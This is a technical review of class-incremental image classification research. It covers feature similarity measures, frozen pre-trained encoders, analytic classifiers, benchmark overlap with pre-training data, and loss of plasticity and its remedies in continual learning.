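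HSIC(K, L) = (1/(b−1)²) Σ_{i,j} K′_{ij} L′_{ij}

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The result lies between 0 and 1. It does not change if we reorder the features or multiply them all by the same number, and the two layers can have different numbers of features.

With one feature per image, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation between the two networks' outputs. Suppose the first network outputs 1 for two cat photographs and −1 for two dog photographs. If the second outputs 2, 2, −2 and −2 for the same four, CKA is 1, because the images are arranged in the same way. If it outputs 1, 1, 1 and −3, which groups one dog with the cats, CKA is 0.33. If it outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1, which groups each cat with a dog, CKA is 0.

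Kim and Han compared the first and last feature extractors at 50 points in the network, using validation images of the first 500 classes. With fine-tuning, similarity was high in the early layers and much lower in the later ones, which fits the usual view that early layers detect general patterns and later ones respond to particular classes. With AFC, similarity stayed high throughout. With POD and AANet, it stayed high in most layers but dropped sharply in a few.

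A method against forgetting should produce high similarity on old classes, so that similarity alone isn't evidence of a problem. Kim and Han ran a more informative check on 100 images from five classes in the last task. They plotted the images' features from the first and last extractors together using t-SNE, which draws long feature vectors as points on a plane. With LUCIR, POD, AANet and AFC, the two sets of points mostly overlapped, although only the last extractor had trained on these classes. With fine-tuning and the joint reference, the two sets lay in different regions.

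Kim and Han also used the CKA results to reduce the computation DER needs. Since the early layers barely change even under fine-tuning, their version keeps one copy of those layers and duplicates only the last block for each task. This cut the computation per image by about 65%, while raising accuracy with a retrained head from 66.9% to 68.4% and final accuracy from 63.8% to 64.7%.

### A method that stops learning features on purpose

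If most methods hardly change their features after the first task, a method that never changes them should score about as well. Kim and Han built such a method, "Exploit", which trains normally on the first 500 classes and then freezes the feature extractor. For each later task, it trains only the new classes' weight vectors, with a loss that covers only those classes, and adds them to the head. It stores no exemplars and needs about ten epochs per task, while the usual methods train for 90 to 120.

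Its final accuracy was 60.5% and its average incremental accuracy was 67.2%. Both are higher than those of every method in the table except DER, and Kim and Han's cheaper version of DER also beat it. (SSIL used a different class order, so that comparison is only approximate.)

The new weight vectors never train against the old ones, which would normally leave the scores of different tasks on different scales. But the head compares only the directions of the feature and weight vectors. This probably limits the problem, since a head trained on all the classes together reached 62.9% on the same features, only 2.4 points more.

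Kim and Han conclude that the standard metrics give a false impression of progress. That seems right if progress means learning better features. Average incremental accuracy measures how well a network recognises classes, and a network can recognise many new classes with old features. The static method learned 500 new classes this way. A score of 66% in this layout is not evidence that a method learned any features after the first task, because freezing the extractor gives 67%. Running a static baseline takes little compute and would show how much of a score needs no feature learning.

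### Is the large first task to blame?

Kim and Han accept that the 500-class layout may partly explain this result, since it puts little pressure on a network to learn new features. But they note that the joint reference still improved by more than ten points from the same starting point, and that DER, a continual learner, improved too.

They also tested AFC and DER on ten equal tasks of 100 classes. With retrained heads, the accuracy of AFC's features rose 6.7 points, from 42.1% after the first task to 48.8% after the last. DER's accuracy rose from about 35% to 64.8%, and the joint reference's rose about 36 points, from about 35% to 70.8%. AFC's final features, after 1,000 classes in ten tasks, were also 14 points worse than its features after it had learned 500 classes together.

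In another check, they added a different corruption, such as noise or blur, to the images in each later task to make those tasks less like the first. AFC's features improved by 1.3 points and DER's by 12.0. These checks make it unlikely that the large first task is the whole explanation, though they cover only one of the five methods with static features.

### Testing the features on other datasets

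Kim and Han judged features by the benchmark's own classes. Cha, Kwak and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Objective Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning*, also tested whether features transfer to other data. They trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-100, either in ten tasks of ten classes or with 50 classes first and then ten tasks of five. They then froze each feature extractor and trained a new linear classifier (a linear probe) on its features, first for all 100 classes and then for three other datasets: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (everyday objects) and CUB-200 (birds). The transfer columns give the average accuracy on those three datasets.

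| Method | Ten equal tasks: own head | Probe | Transfer | 50 classes first: own head | Probe | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with exemplars | 37.2 | 56.1 | 44.1 | 37.0 | 56.1 | 41.7 |
| BiC | 44.6 | 61.6 | 52.2 | 46.5 | 60.6 | 51.7 |
| POD | 50.7 | 53.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 56.7 |
| SSIL | 53.1 | 55.4 | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 54.4 |
| AFC | 54.9 | 55.7 | 46.4 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
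| Joint training | 75.6 | 74.3 | 59.6 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 59.8 |

BiC penalises changes to the old network's outputs, then rescales the new classes' logits to reduce recency bias. With ten equal tasks, it had the best features of the five methods on both tests, but the accuracy of its own head was ten points below AFC's. Plain fine-tuning had slightly better probe accuracy than POD, SSIL and AFC, although its own head was far less accurate. AFC's own head came within a point of its probe accuracy, so almost any further gain would have to come from better features.

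Cha and colleagues attribute the high scores to better heads. For SSIL, they showed that the head's weights were closer to the probe's weights than the fine-tuning head's weights were. They could not make this comparison for POD and AFC, which use a different kind of head, so for those two the explanation is an inference.

When the first task had 50 classes, a layout that rewards stability, the same three methods had the best features as well as the best scores. Their probe accuracy rose by about five points over the ten later tasks, when matching joint training would have taken a rise of about 11. With ten equal tasks, AFC's probe accuracy rose from 29.9% to 55.7%. Kim and Han found much less improvement, perhaps because their first task had ten times as many classes and left less to learn. These methods do learn some features after the first task, but far fewer than joint training does.

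How methods train on the first task also affects comparisons, so Zhou and colleagues used the same training recipe for the methods they compared. Cha and colleagues shortened the first task's training for POD and AFC until their probe accuracy matched SSIL's to within about a point. This lowered POD's starting accuracy by only two points, but its final accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.9%, which put it behind SSIL instead of ahead.

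*Towards More Diverse Evaluation of Class Incremental Learning* (2025), a revised version of the work, reports the same main findings. These experiments used networks that started from random weights, which was the usual practice at the time.

### Frozen encoders in 2026

Some methods start from a pre-trained network and never change it. *TAP* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, November 2026) reported the highest accuracy among nine methods on all nine of its datasets, in both the equal and the half-first layout. Its method uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its description similar vectors, and keeps both networks frozen.

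For each new class, TAP stores the number of training images, their average feature vector and a matrix that describes how the vectors spread around the average. It scores a test image by combining how well the image fits each class's distribution with how well it matches written descriptions of the class. The only trainable part is a set of weights that set how much each description template counts. On ImageNet-R, training those weights added 0.14 points to average incremental accuracy, so nearly all of TAP's 88.06% came from fixed features and stored statistics. Training on all ten tasks took 161 seconds on one graphics card, while two competing methods that adapt CLIP took 29 and 40 minutes.

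Two of their simpler baselines show that a network can score well while learning little. The first matches each image to the class names and uses no training images. The second assigns each image to the class whose average feature vector is most similar to the image's own. The table gives final accuracy in percent after ten equal tasks.

| Dataset | Class names only | Average vector per class | TAP |
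|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 89.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.3 | 74.6 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4 | 76.6 | 84.2 |
| FGVC-Aircraft (aircraft models) | 18.5 | 47.9 | 64.6 |

On Food-101, a system that learned nothing during the benchmark finished about four points behind the best method. Its average incremental accuracy on ImageNet-R was 83.5%, which would look like strong continual learning to someone who saw only the score. Aircraft is a better test because the class names alone give a low score, but the improvement there still comes from statistics about fixed features.

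The second baseline had exactly the same final accuracy on these four datasets whether the classes arrived in ten equal tasks or half of them came first, because a class's average vector does not depend on when the class arrives. The sequence makes the benchmark a test of continual learning, but it has no effect on this baseline's final result.

The same is true of analytic classifiers, which calculate the head's weights with a formula instead of training them step by step. If F holds the feature vectors, one row per image, and Y the correct labels, the weights are

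W = (FᵀF + λI)⁻¹ FᵀY

where λ is a small constant that keeps the weights from growing too large and I is the identity matrix. Both FᵀF and FᵀY are sums over images, so each task only has to add its own share, and the method can then discard the images. The final head is the same as if all the data had been available at once, so the head forgets nothing.

This works only while the features stay fixed. If the extractor changes, the stored sums describe feature vectors that the network no longer produces. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Analytic Class-Incremental Learning through Vision-Language Calibration*, call this the recursive dilemma. Their method, VILA, trains small added modules on the first task only, then freezes them and joins their features to those of a frozen CLIP encoder. Over 12 combinations of dataset and task count, its final accuracy averaged 85.1%. The next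 two methods, LoRanPAC and RanPAC, are also analytic and averaged 79.6% and 77.6%. L2P, which trains its prompts on every task, averaged 57.0%.

For a frozen encoder, the change measured by Kim and Han's test is zero by definition, so a high score doesn't show whether the network could learn new features if a task required them.

### When pre-training already covered the test classes

Like ImageNet-R, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 share classes with common pre-training data. *Class Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) replaced a rival method's ImageNet-21K encoder with CLIP's because the overlap between ImageNet-21K and these benchmarks would bias the results. But CLIP's captioned images probably include most of the same everyday things, so the swap makes the comparison fairer without removing the overlap.

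A stricter approach is to remove the shared classes before pre-training. A group that did this in 2022 dropped 389 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes because they were similar or identical to classes in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, which gives a rough idea of how much these popular benchmarks share with ordinary pre-training. *Advancing Prompt-Based Methods for Replay-Independent General Continual Learning* (2025) used the same list of removed classes to check that its gains did not come from overlap.

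The test images themselves can also leak. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, searched LAION, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for copies of benchmark images. They found identical or nearly identical copies of 4.6% of ImageNet's test images. A CLIP-style model trained on LAION classified 67.7% of the near-copied ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 53.5% of the others. Part of this difference may arise because widely circulated images are easier to recognise, which a random control group does not rule out. Removing the near-copies lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 points, so copied images probably matter less than shared classes for ImageNet.

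Researchers have tried to show that overlap between pre-training data and test classes does not explain their results. *Singular Value Fine-tuning for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) cites an average accuracy of 70.1% on ImageNet-R with an encoder pre-trained on ImageNet. This is weak evidence, because the two datasets share classes. Zhao and colleagues replaced the CLIP image encoder in VILA with DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, and report that the method still did well. The method therefore does not depend on CLIP's captions, but DINOv2 may still have been trained on pictures of the test classes.

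### The case for leaving the features alone

Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2025) argue in *CIFNet* that a strong pre-trained network may not need further feature training, because only the head needs updating if the features already separate the new classes. Their analytic method used up to 20 times less energy than methods that train step by step, and had competitive accuracy. They accept that it may do worse when the new images differ strongly from the pre-training images.

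Panos, Kobe and colleagues (2023), in *First Session Adaptation*, offer a related argument for training the features once. Training on the first task adapts a pre-trained network to the kind of images it will classify. Later tasks usually come from the same dataset, so the ideal features change less, while every further update risks worsening performance on old classes. Their method adapts the feature extractor on the first task, freezes it, and then updates only a head built from class averages and a shared measure of spread. It significantly outperformed the best existing methods in 15 of 16 settings. They conclude that methods which keep adapting the extractor were not working as expected.

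Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, found that features that were never learned can beat some continual learners. They passed raw pixels through a fixed random transformation and classified the results by their distance from class averages. When the network saw each image only once and classes arrived one at a time, their method reached 28.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The best continual learning method reached 26.5%, and joint training with a single pass reached 33.0%.

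One experiment used a frozen pre-trained transformer in place of the random transformation and compared its features with SLCA, a method that keeps training the whole network slowly. The frozen features matched SLCA on CIFAR-100 and scored 67.1% to SLCA's 18.2% on Stanford Cars, a dataset of car models. The test was harsh for SLCA because each task after the first had only one class, so the network had nothing to compare it with.

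The same experiments show where better features would help. Joint training can adapt the features to all the classes, so its lead over a simple classifier on frozen features is a rough estimate of the most that feature learning could add. The figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Frozen features | Joint training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 7.0 |
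| Stanford Cars | 67.1 | 86.9 | 19.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 64.9 | 86.6 | 21.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 42.2 | 70.8 | 28.6 |

For a user who wants to recognise birds with little computation, the defenders of frozen features are right, since improving the features would barely help. For the same reason, CUB-200 is a poor test of whether a method can learn features. ImageNet-A leaves much more room for improvement, although its small training set may make that improvement hard to achieve.

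### Learning features after the first task

Zhao and colleagues defend the analytic approach but say its main weakness is representation rigidity, meaning that features suited to the first task may lack what later classes need. They tested this by adapting a pre-trained transformer on the first task only and then using an analytic head. Without adaptation, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 84.6% with both 10 and 20 tasks. With LoRA's added matrices, it was 90.6% with 10 tasks but 3.4% with 20, when the first task had only five classes.

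They attribute the collapse to specialising too narrowly on the first task, but the evidence for this is mixed. On ImageNet-R, the same set-up fell only from 78.9% to 77.3% when the number of tasks doubled, and adapters, another kind of added module, fell only from 90.8% to 89.4% on CIFAR-100. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that LoRA may have fitted the first task too poorly. The experiment does show that a single round of adaptation can go badly wrong, and that a frozen extractor cannot then recover.

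VILA addresses rigidity by adding a second set of frozen features, which gives the head more features to use but does not restore feature learning. In *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning*, Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2026) let the network change later. Their method, PLASTIC, starts from first-session adaptation, which they say struggles when tasks differ as much as they do in practice. It then uses unlabelled test images to adjust the transformer's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. A second network acts as a teacher to keep these updates stable.

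PLASTIC reportedly beat other methods based on pre-trained networks consistently and handled corrupted images better. Because the test images have no labels, updating on them can adapt the network to how the images look but gives little direct information about what separates two new classes. Most competing methods never use these images, so PLASTIC also has more data to work with.

In *MILES*, Jiang and colleagues train new features on the labelled images of each task. They point out that a module placed after a frozen encoder can only rework the encoder's output, so it is hard for the module to extract anything further from the image. For every task, they therefore add a small sub-network that takes in both the image and the encoder's intermediate signals, and join its output to the frozen features. Earlier sub-networks stay unchanged, which protects old classes as DER does but with far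 fewer weights.

With ten tasks, MILES had higher average incremental accuracy on all six datasets than FeCAM, which does not update its encoder. The lead ranged from 1.8 points on CUB-200 to 5.9 on ImageNet-R. This fits the idea that new features help most where frozen ones fall short, but MILES also compares images with classes differently from FeCAM, so the lead does not measure feature learning alone. Retraining one classifier on the features from each stage, as Kim and Han did, would separate the two effects.

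## Can a class-incremental benchmark show a network losing its ability to learn?

A network that learns few new features during a benchmark may still be able to learn them. Showing that it has lost this ability requires comparing it with a freshly initialised network. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison using a modified class-incremental test on CIFAR-100. The main change is that the network keeps training on the images of all earlier classes.

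Keeping the old images almost entirely removes forgetting and recency bias, because every class seen so far has the same number of training images. If the network still does worse than it should, something other than forgetting is the cause.

### Adding five classes at a time

The network starts with five classes and receives five more at each of 19 later steps, until it has all 100. Dohare and colleagues divided each class's 600 images into 450 for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. They used a ResNet-18 with the usual aids to good performance: batch normalisation, weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero), and random flips, crops and small rotations of the training images. They call this the base system. At each step, or increment, they:

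1. restored the weights that had the best validation accuracy during the previous increment, which amounts to early stopping;
2. added five randomly initialised outputs to the head;
3. trained for 200 epochs on all the images of the classes so far;
4. measured accuracy on the test images of the same classes.

The learning rate was 0.1 for 60 epochs, 0.02 for the next 60, 0.004 for 40 and 0.0008 for the last 40. It went back to 0.1 at the start of each increment, so the network never had to learn new classes at the low rate used at the end of the previous increment.

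Each increment takes more updates than the last because the training set grows. With batches of 90, training on the first five classes takes 25 updates per epoch and 5,000 in total, while training on all 100 classes takes 100,000 in total. The network makes 1.05 million updates over the whole sequence.

### The network trained from scratch

Because the problem gets harder as classes arrive, Dohare and colleagues trained a control for each increment. It had the same architecture and settings as the base system, but it started from new random weights and trained only on the classes available at that increment. Both networks face an equally hard problem, so the difference in accuracy between them reflects the earlier training. (Their other image test, thousands of two-class problems drawn from ImageNet, needs no such control because its difficulty stays constant.)

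The results are averages over 30 runs. At first the incrementally trained network was more accurate than the control, so earlier training helped. After about 40 classes it fell behind, and the gap kept widening. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower, which Dohare and colleagues compare to the drop in accuracy from removing batch normalisation.

The incremental network should have had the advantage, because by the last increment it had already trained on 95 of the 100 classes and had made about ten times as many updates as the control, which made 100,000.

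For every algorithm in the experiment, a class's accuracy was unrelated to when the class had arrived. This confirms that neither forgetting nor recency bias caused the gap. Comparing accuracy on new and old classes would not have revealed the problem, because the network had become worse at all of them.

The curves cross at forty classes, the eighth increment, and by then the network had made 180,000 updates. A standard run on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, 170 epochs per task and no exemplars makes about 66,000. Dohare and colleagues say that loss of plasticity may not occur over a small number of tasks, and in their test a network stopped after five or six increments would have looked better than a fresh one. It isn't clear whether the number of updates or the number of changes in the data matters more, but many class-incremental benchmarks probably have too few of both to show a decline like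 this one.

### Inactive units and stable rank

A unit, or artificial neuron, in a ResNet usually applies the ReLU function, which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. When a unit outputs zero for an image, no gradient flows back through it, so that image does not change the weights leading into it. A unit that outputs zero for every image therefore stops learning. Dohare and colleagues also counted the units that were active less than 1% of the time, and in the base system the count rose rapidly as classes were added.

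Their other measure, the stable rank, shows how varied the features are. Put the feature vectors of many images into a matrix, one row per image, and compute its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly the features extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold more than 99% of the total:

stable rank = min { k : (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_q) > 0.99 }

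where q is the number of singular values. The last layer before the head has 512 units. If all 512 singular values were equal, the stable rank would be 507. If ten directions held 99.5% of the total, it would be at most ten, and most of the 512 units would be repeating information that others already supply. The base system's stable rank fell much further than that of the two systems with remedies described below.

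Dohare and colleagues suggest that a network with low-rank features is a bad starting point for new data, since most of its units contribute little or nothing, but the evidence is a correlation. Something else must also contribute, because in another of their tests, on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels, networks trained with dropout (which switches off random units during training) lost more plasticity than ordinary ones, despite having similar weight sizes, rank and numbers of inactive units.

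### Adding noise or replacing units

They tried two remedies. One was Shrink and Perturb, which Ash and Adams proposed in 2020 for warm starts (training that continues from already trained weights). It shrinks all the weights slightly and adds a little random noise to them, in this experiment at every update. The base system already had weight decay of the same strength, so only the noise was new. The noise can make inactive units active again. It reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it.

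Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, adds randomness only where the network makes least use of its units. It trains as usual, but also keeps a running score of how much each unit contributes to the next layer. For unit i, with output h_i and outgoing weights w_{i,k}, the score after each update is

u_i ← 0.99 × u_i + 0.01 × |h_i| × Σ_k |w_{i,k}|

A unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or if the next layer gives it little weight. The method replaces a small share of the units in each layer, starting with the lowest score. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and outgoing weights of zero. Because of the zeros, the new unit does not affect the network's output at first, but it also has a score of zero. To avoid replacing it again immediately, the method replaces only mature units, which have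 gone a set number of updates without being replaced.

On CIFAR-100 the best settings were a maturity threshold of 1,000 updates and a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵ per update. In a layer of 512 units, this rate replaces about one unit every 200 updates. Over 1.05 million updates, that is about 5,400 replacements, more than ten times the number of units in the layer.

With continual backpropagation, the network never fell behind the control and finished with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. It had almost no inactive units and kept a high stable rank. Dohare and colleagues take this as evidence that loss of plasticity is not inherent to neural networks.

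The method does not reduce forgetting, and the paper does not claim that it does. It scores each unit using current data only. In a standard benchmark, where the old images are gone, a unit that responds mainly to old classes would get a low score and could be replaced. The paper suggests a score with a longer memory as a possible solution.

### Later versions of the test

Three later papers used or modified the test. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, kept the 20 increments and the old images but removed the random changes to the images and the falling learning rate. Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, also used 20 steps and kept the old data, but with other networks and a second dataset, Tiny ImageNet. Razavi Rohani, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive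 Linearity Injection*, ran a class-incremental test with a ResNet-18 and a second test, Class-Split CIFAR-100, in which each task contains only new classes.

| Test | Training images at each step | Network | Fresh network for comparison | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohare and colleagues | all classes so far | ResNet-18 | yes | no loss of plasticity |
| Prakash and colleagues | all classes so far | ResNet-18 with two extra layers | yes | lost plasticity |
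| Han and colleagues | all classes so far | small vision transformer; VGG-16 | yes | poor |
| Razavi Rohani and colleagues, class-incremental | five more classes each time | ResNet-18 | no | not tested |
| Razavi Rohani and colleagues, Class-Split | five new classes only | small convolutional network | yes | not tested |

Prakash and colleagues reproduced the main finding in the closest repetition. With five runs per method, a network trained in the ordinary way again lost plasticity compared with one that they reset at each increment. The effect therefore does not depend on image augmentation or on the particular learning-rate schedule.

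### Disagreement about the remedies

Continual backpropagation eliminated the loss of learning ability in the original experiment. It failed on Prakash and colleagues' version of the test but succeeded on their three other benchmarks. Han and colleagues found that it did poorly, as did two other methods that reset individual units.

Weight decay may be part of the explanation. Dohare and colleagues added continual backpropagation to a base system that already used weight decay. Prakash and colleagues appear to have tested the method on CIFAR-100 without a weight penalty, since they describe adding one only for their test with a simulated walking robot. Dohare and colleagues had found in their own robot experiments that, without a weight penalty, the method was highly sensitive to its settings.

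The settings also differed. Prakash and colleagues tried replacement rates of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ and got the best results with the lowest rate, which replaces one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 2,000 updates. Because replacing units less often worked better, inactive units were probably not the main problem in their version.

Han and colleagues offer another reason, citing earlier work in which methods that preserve trainability (the ability to fit the training data) brought only limited gains in generalisation (accuracy on unseen data). Class-incremental test accuracy depends on both. Without random changes to the images, a network can fit its training set more easily, so a gap in test accuracy is more likely to come from poor generalisation, which new units may do little to improve.

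The results for weight penalties conflict in the opposite direction. Dohare and colleagues' base system used a weight decay of 0.0005, the best of three values they tried, and still lost plasticity. Prakash and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.0001 was enough to keep up with the reset network, and they counted any method that outperformed the reset network as having maintained plasticity. But a weight penalty often improves accuracy on unseen images in ordinary training, especially without augmentation. If the reset network trained without the penalty, some of the method's success would come from this improvement rather than from maintained plasticity. The cleanest control is a fresh network trained with the same method.

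Prakash and colleagues' method, L2-ER, combines the weight penalty with a term that rewards varied features, and it preserved the network's ability to learn in all four of their benchmarks. The feature term alone did not prevent the loss of this ability in any of them, which is evidence that low rank is not the whole cause.

Han and colleagues change the weights only when new classes arrive. Their method, FIRE, replaces each weight matrix W with the closest matrix whose columns are perpendicular and of length one:

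W* = W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

All the singular values of W* equal 1, so no direction dominates the others, and staying close to W should preserve much of what the network has learned. Computing W* exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it by repeatedly applying a formula that turns each singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98.

FIRE performed well on CIFAR-100 with a small vision transformer and on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, with no drop in accuracy after each change. A full reset caused a sharp drop each time because the network had to relearn everything. Han and colleagues' version of Shrink and Perturb, which moves the weights partway back to their initial values when new data arrive, avoided the drop but was less accurate than FIRE. These results are averages over three runs. Han and colleagues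 note that they tested FIRE only with access to past data.

### Disagreement about the internal signs

The number of inactive units grew in Dohare and colleagues' experiment, but Prakash and colleagues found that it fell as classes were added. They give two reasons. More classes bring more varied test images, so a unit is more likely to respond to at least one of them. Also, early in the sequence, when only a few outputs are in use, the network overfits to its few classes and many units become inactive, but this effect fades later.

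The different definitions probably contribute as well. Dohare and colleagues counted units that were active less than 1% of the time, while Prakash and colleagues describe a dead unit as one that outputs zero for every input. A unit that responds to one image in 200 is inactive by the first definition, however many images are used. By the second, it has a 78% chance of looking dead on 50 random images and less than a 1% chance on 1,000.

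Prakash and colleagues solve the problem by comparing each count with the reset network's, as Dohare and colleagues did for accuracy. A count above the reset network's suggests lost plasticity, but a falling count alone doesn't show whether plasticity was lost.

A similar problem arises when their proposed explanation for lost plasticity is applied to this benchmark. They argue that training on many tasks flattens the loss in most directions around the current weights, so gradient descent can make progress in only a few. They measure this by counting how many eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, are clearly different from zero when a new task begins. On tasks of equal difficulty, a higher count was associated with higher accuracy.

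The relationship was much less clear over the 20 increments of CIFAR-100, though it was clearer in the first ten. Half the classes are new to the network at the second increment but only five in 100 at the twentieth, so by then a measurement at the start of the task is almost the same as one at the end of the previous task. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the count is not an accurate measure of the collapse on this benchmark, although they report that the methods that lost plasticity had sparser Hessians.

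### Class-Split CIFAR-100

Class-Split CIFAR-100 avoids the growing difficulty. Each task has five new classes with 500 training images each, and the network trains on them for 20 epochs without any old images. Razavi Rohani and colleagues record the accuracy on every training batch and average it over the task:

online accuracy = (1/M) Σ_j a_j

where M is the number of batches and a_j the accuracy on batch j. They also measure accuracy on test images for each task. Neither score covers old classes, so a network can forget them without penalty. The tasks are roughly equal in difficulty, which makes a falling curve easier to interpret than in the growing test. The online score also rewards fast learning, because the low accuracy of the first batches counts towards the average.

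Their method, AdaLin, changes the function that each unit applies to its input x. If φ is the usual function, the new one is

f(x) = φ(x) + α x g(x)

where α is a number that each unit learns, and g(x) is close to 1 where φ is flat and 0 where it is steepest. The added term gives the unit a gradient in regions where it would otherwise have almost none. With ReLU, the result is a unit that outputs αx instead of zero for negative inputs, which is an existing design called PReLU. Such a unit cannot become inactive in the way that Dohare and colleagues describe unless α is zero.

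AdaLin had the highest test accuracy of the methods compared on Class-Split, and it did better than networks trained from scratch on each task. This suggests that earlier training helped it learn new classes. But the networks trained from scratch used plain ReLU, so part of AdaLin's lead over them could come from a better activation function, which would help a fresh network too.

Ordinary continued training with ReLU did not lose plasticity on Class-Split either, which seems to contradict Dohare and colleagues. Differences between the tests could explain this. Class-Split trains a network of only about 40,000 weights for at most about 62,500 updates across all 20 tasks, a sixteenth of the number in Dohare and colleagues' test. The network also learns five classes at a time, while in their test it has to fit up to 100 at once. A network could lose the ability to reach high accuracy on 100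 classes and still easily learn to separate five.

Class-Split can still detect severe failures. CReLU, a design in which each unit outputs the positive and negative parts of its input separately, fell to nearly random accuracy after about ten tasks, even though it had the highest feature rank of all the methods. The plain ReLU network lost no plasticity, even though its weights grew and its units came to switch between positive and negative values far less often. So neither rank nor weight size would have identified the network that had stopped learning on this benchmark.

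In their class-incremental test, Razavi Rohani and colleagues measured accuracy on the test images of all 100 classes after every step, including classes the network had not seen yet. A network that has seen five classes cannot score above 5% on this test, so accuracy rises throughout even if learning gets worse. AdaLin stayed ahead of ReLU, CReLU and one other design, but the comparison included no network trained from scratch. AdaLin was therefore the better choice for this ResNet-18, but its lead could have been just as large if none of the networks had lost plasticity.

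## What besides lost plasticity can lower the score, and which tests rule it out?

If a network that learned its classes in steps is less accurate than a fresh network trained on the same classes, its earlier training has harmed it, but the comparison doesn't show how. It may have lost trainability, or it may still fit its training images perfectly but generalise worse.

According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), networks lose trainability when they learn a series of unrelated tasks, and they lose generalisation when they continue training from weights trained on part of the data. Dohare and colleagues also distinguish the two losses. They think the one they studied is largely a loss of the ability to optimise new objectives, and they leave open whether the same mechanism causes both losses.

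### Warm starts

The clearest example of lost generalisation involves no new classes. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) split a training set at random into two halves. They trained one network on one half until it stopped improving and then on all the images (a warm start). They trained another on all the images from a random initialisation. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets fitted their training images as well as possible, but the warm-started one was less accurate on held-out images. The table gives held-out accuracy in percent for networks trained with the Adam optimiser and no data augmentation.

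| Dataset | ResNet-18, fresh | ResNet-18, warm start | Logistic regression, fresh | Logistic regression, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 74.4 | 33.8 | 33.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.6 | 93.5 | 22.4 | 22.2 |

Logistic regression is a classifier head applied directly to the pixels. Training approaches the same minimum loss from any starting point, so a warm start makes little difference. A deep network can reach almost zero training loss with many different sets of weights, some of which generalise worse than others.

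A few epochs on the first half of the data were enough to lower the final accuracy. In another experiment, Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images to a ResNet-18's training set 1,000 at a time, in random order, and trained the network to convergence after each addition. Its accuracy fell further and further behind that of a network retrained from scratch each time. This widening gap resembles the one in the growing CIFAR-100 test of Dohare and colleagues, although no new classes arrived here.

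Tuning could close the gap. Ash and Adams tried every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates, and some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones. But those networks took about as long to train as the fresh ones, and their final weights had little in common with their starting weights, so they had apparently forgotten what they learned in the first stage. Weight penalties helped, but a fresh network with the same penalty still did better.

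Ash and Adams designed Shrink and Perturb for this problem. In its original form it acts only when new data arrive:

θ ← λθ + p

Here θ is a weight, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and p is a little random noise. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, shrinking multiplies every logit by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, the factor is 0.216. The logits for cat, chicken and dog in the earlier example would fall from 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 to 0.22, 0.48 and 0.06. The network would still answer "chicken", but with a probability of 0.41 instead of 0.69, so an image it had already learned would again produce a sizeable error. In an ordinary warm start, new images produce much larger gradients than old ones. Shrinking narrows this gap, and Ash and Adams think that is why it works. With λ = 0.6, the method matched retraining from scratch in much less time.

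Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, used a more extreme version of the test, training a ResNet-18 on 10% of CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs and then on the full dataset. Dropout made this network more accurate, but it helped one trained on all the data from the start almost as much, so the gap between the two narrowed by only about 0.8 points. Park and colleagues conclude that dropout improves generalisation without restoring plasticity. Their own method, which drops each unit's positive and negative inputs at different rates, appears to have left a gap of 3.3 points, compared with 10.9 for ordinary training, though the paper's wording is ambiguous.

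The same group also tested trainability by having an eight-layer network memorise MNIST images with random labels that changed from task to task. Training accuracy declined more at higher dropout rates. A remedy can therefore raise accuracy on unseen images while reducing the network's ability to fit new data, which is another reason to compare the network with a fresh one that uses the same remedy.

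Warm starts are still a practical problem. *Meta-learning accelerates detector design optimization* (2026) compared two ways of continuing training on a growing dataset and found that the better one depended on the task. It recommends trying both on a small scale first.

### What changes along with the number of classes

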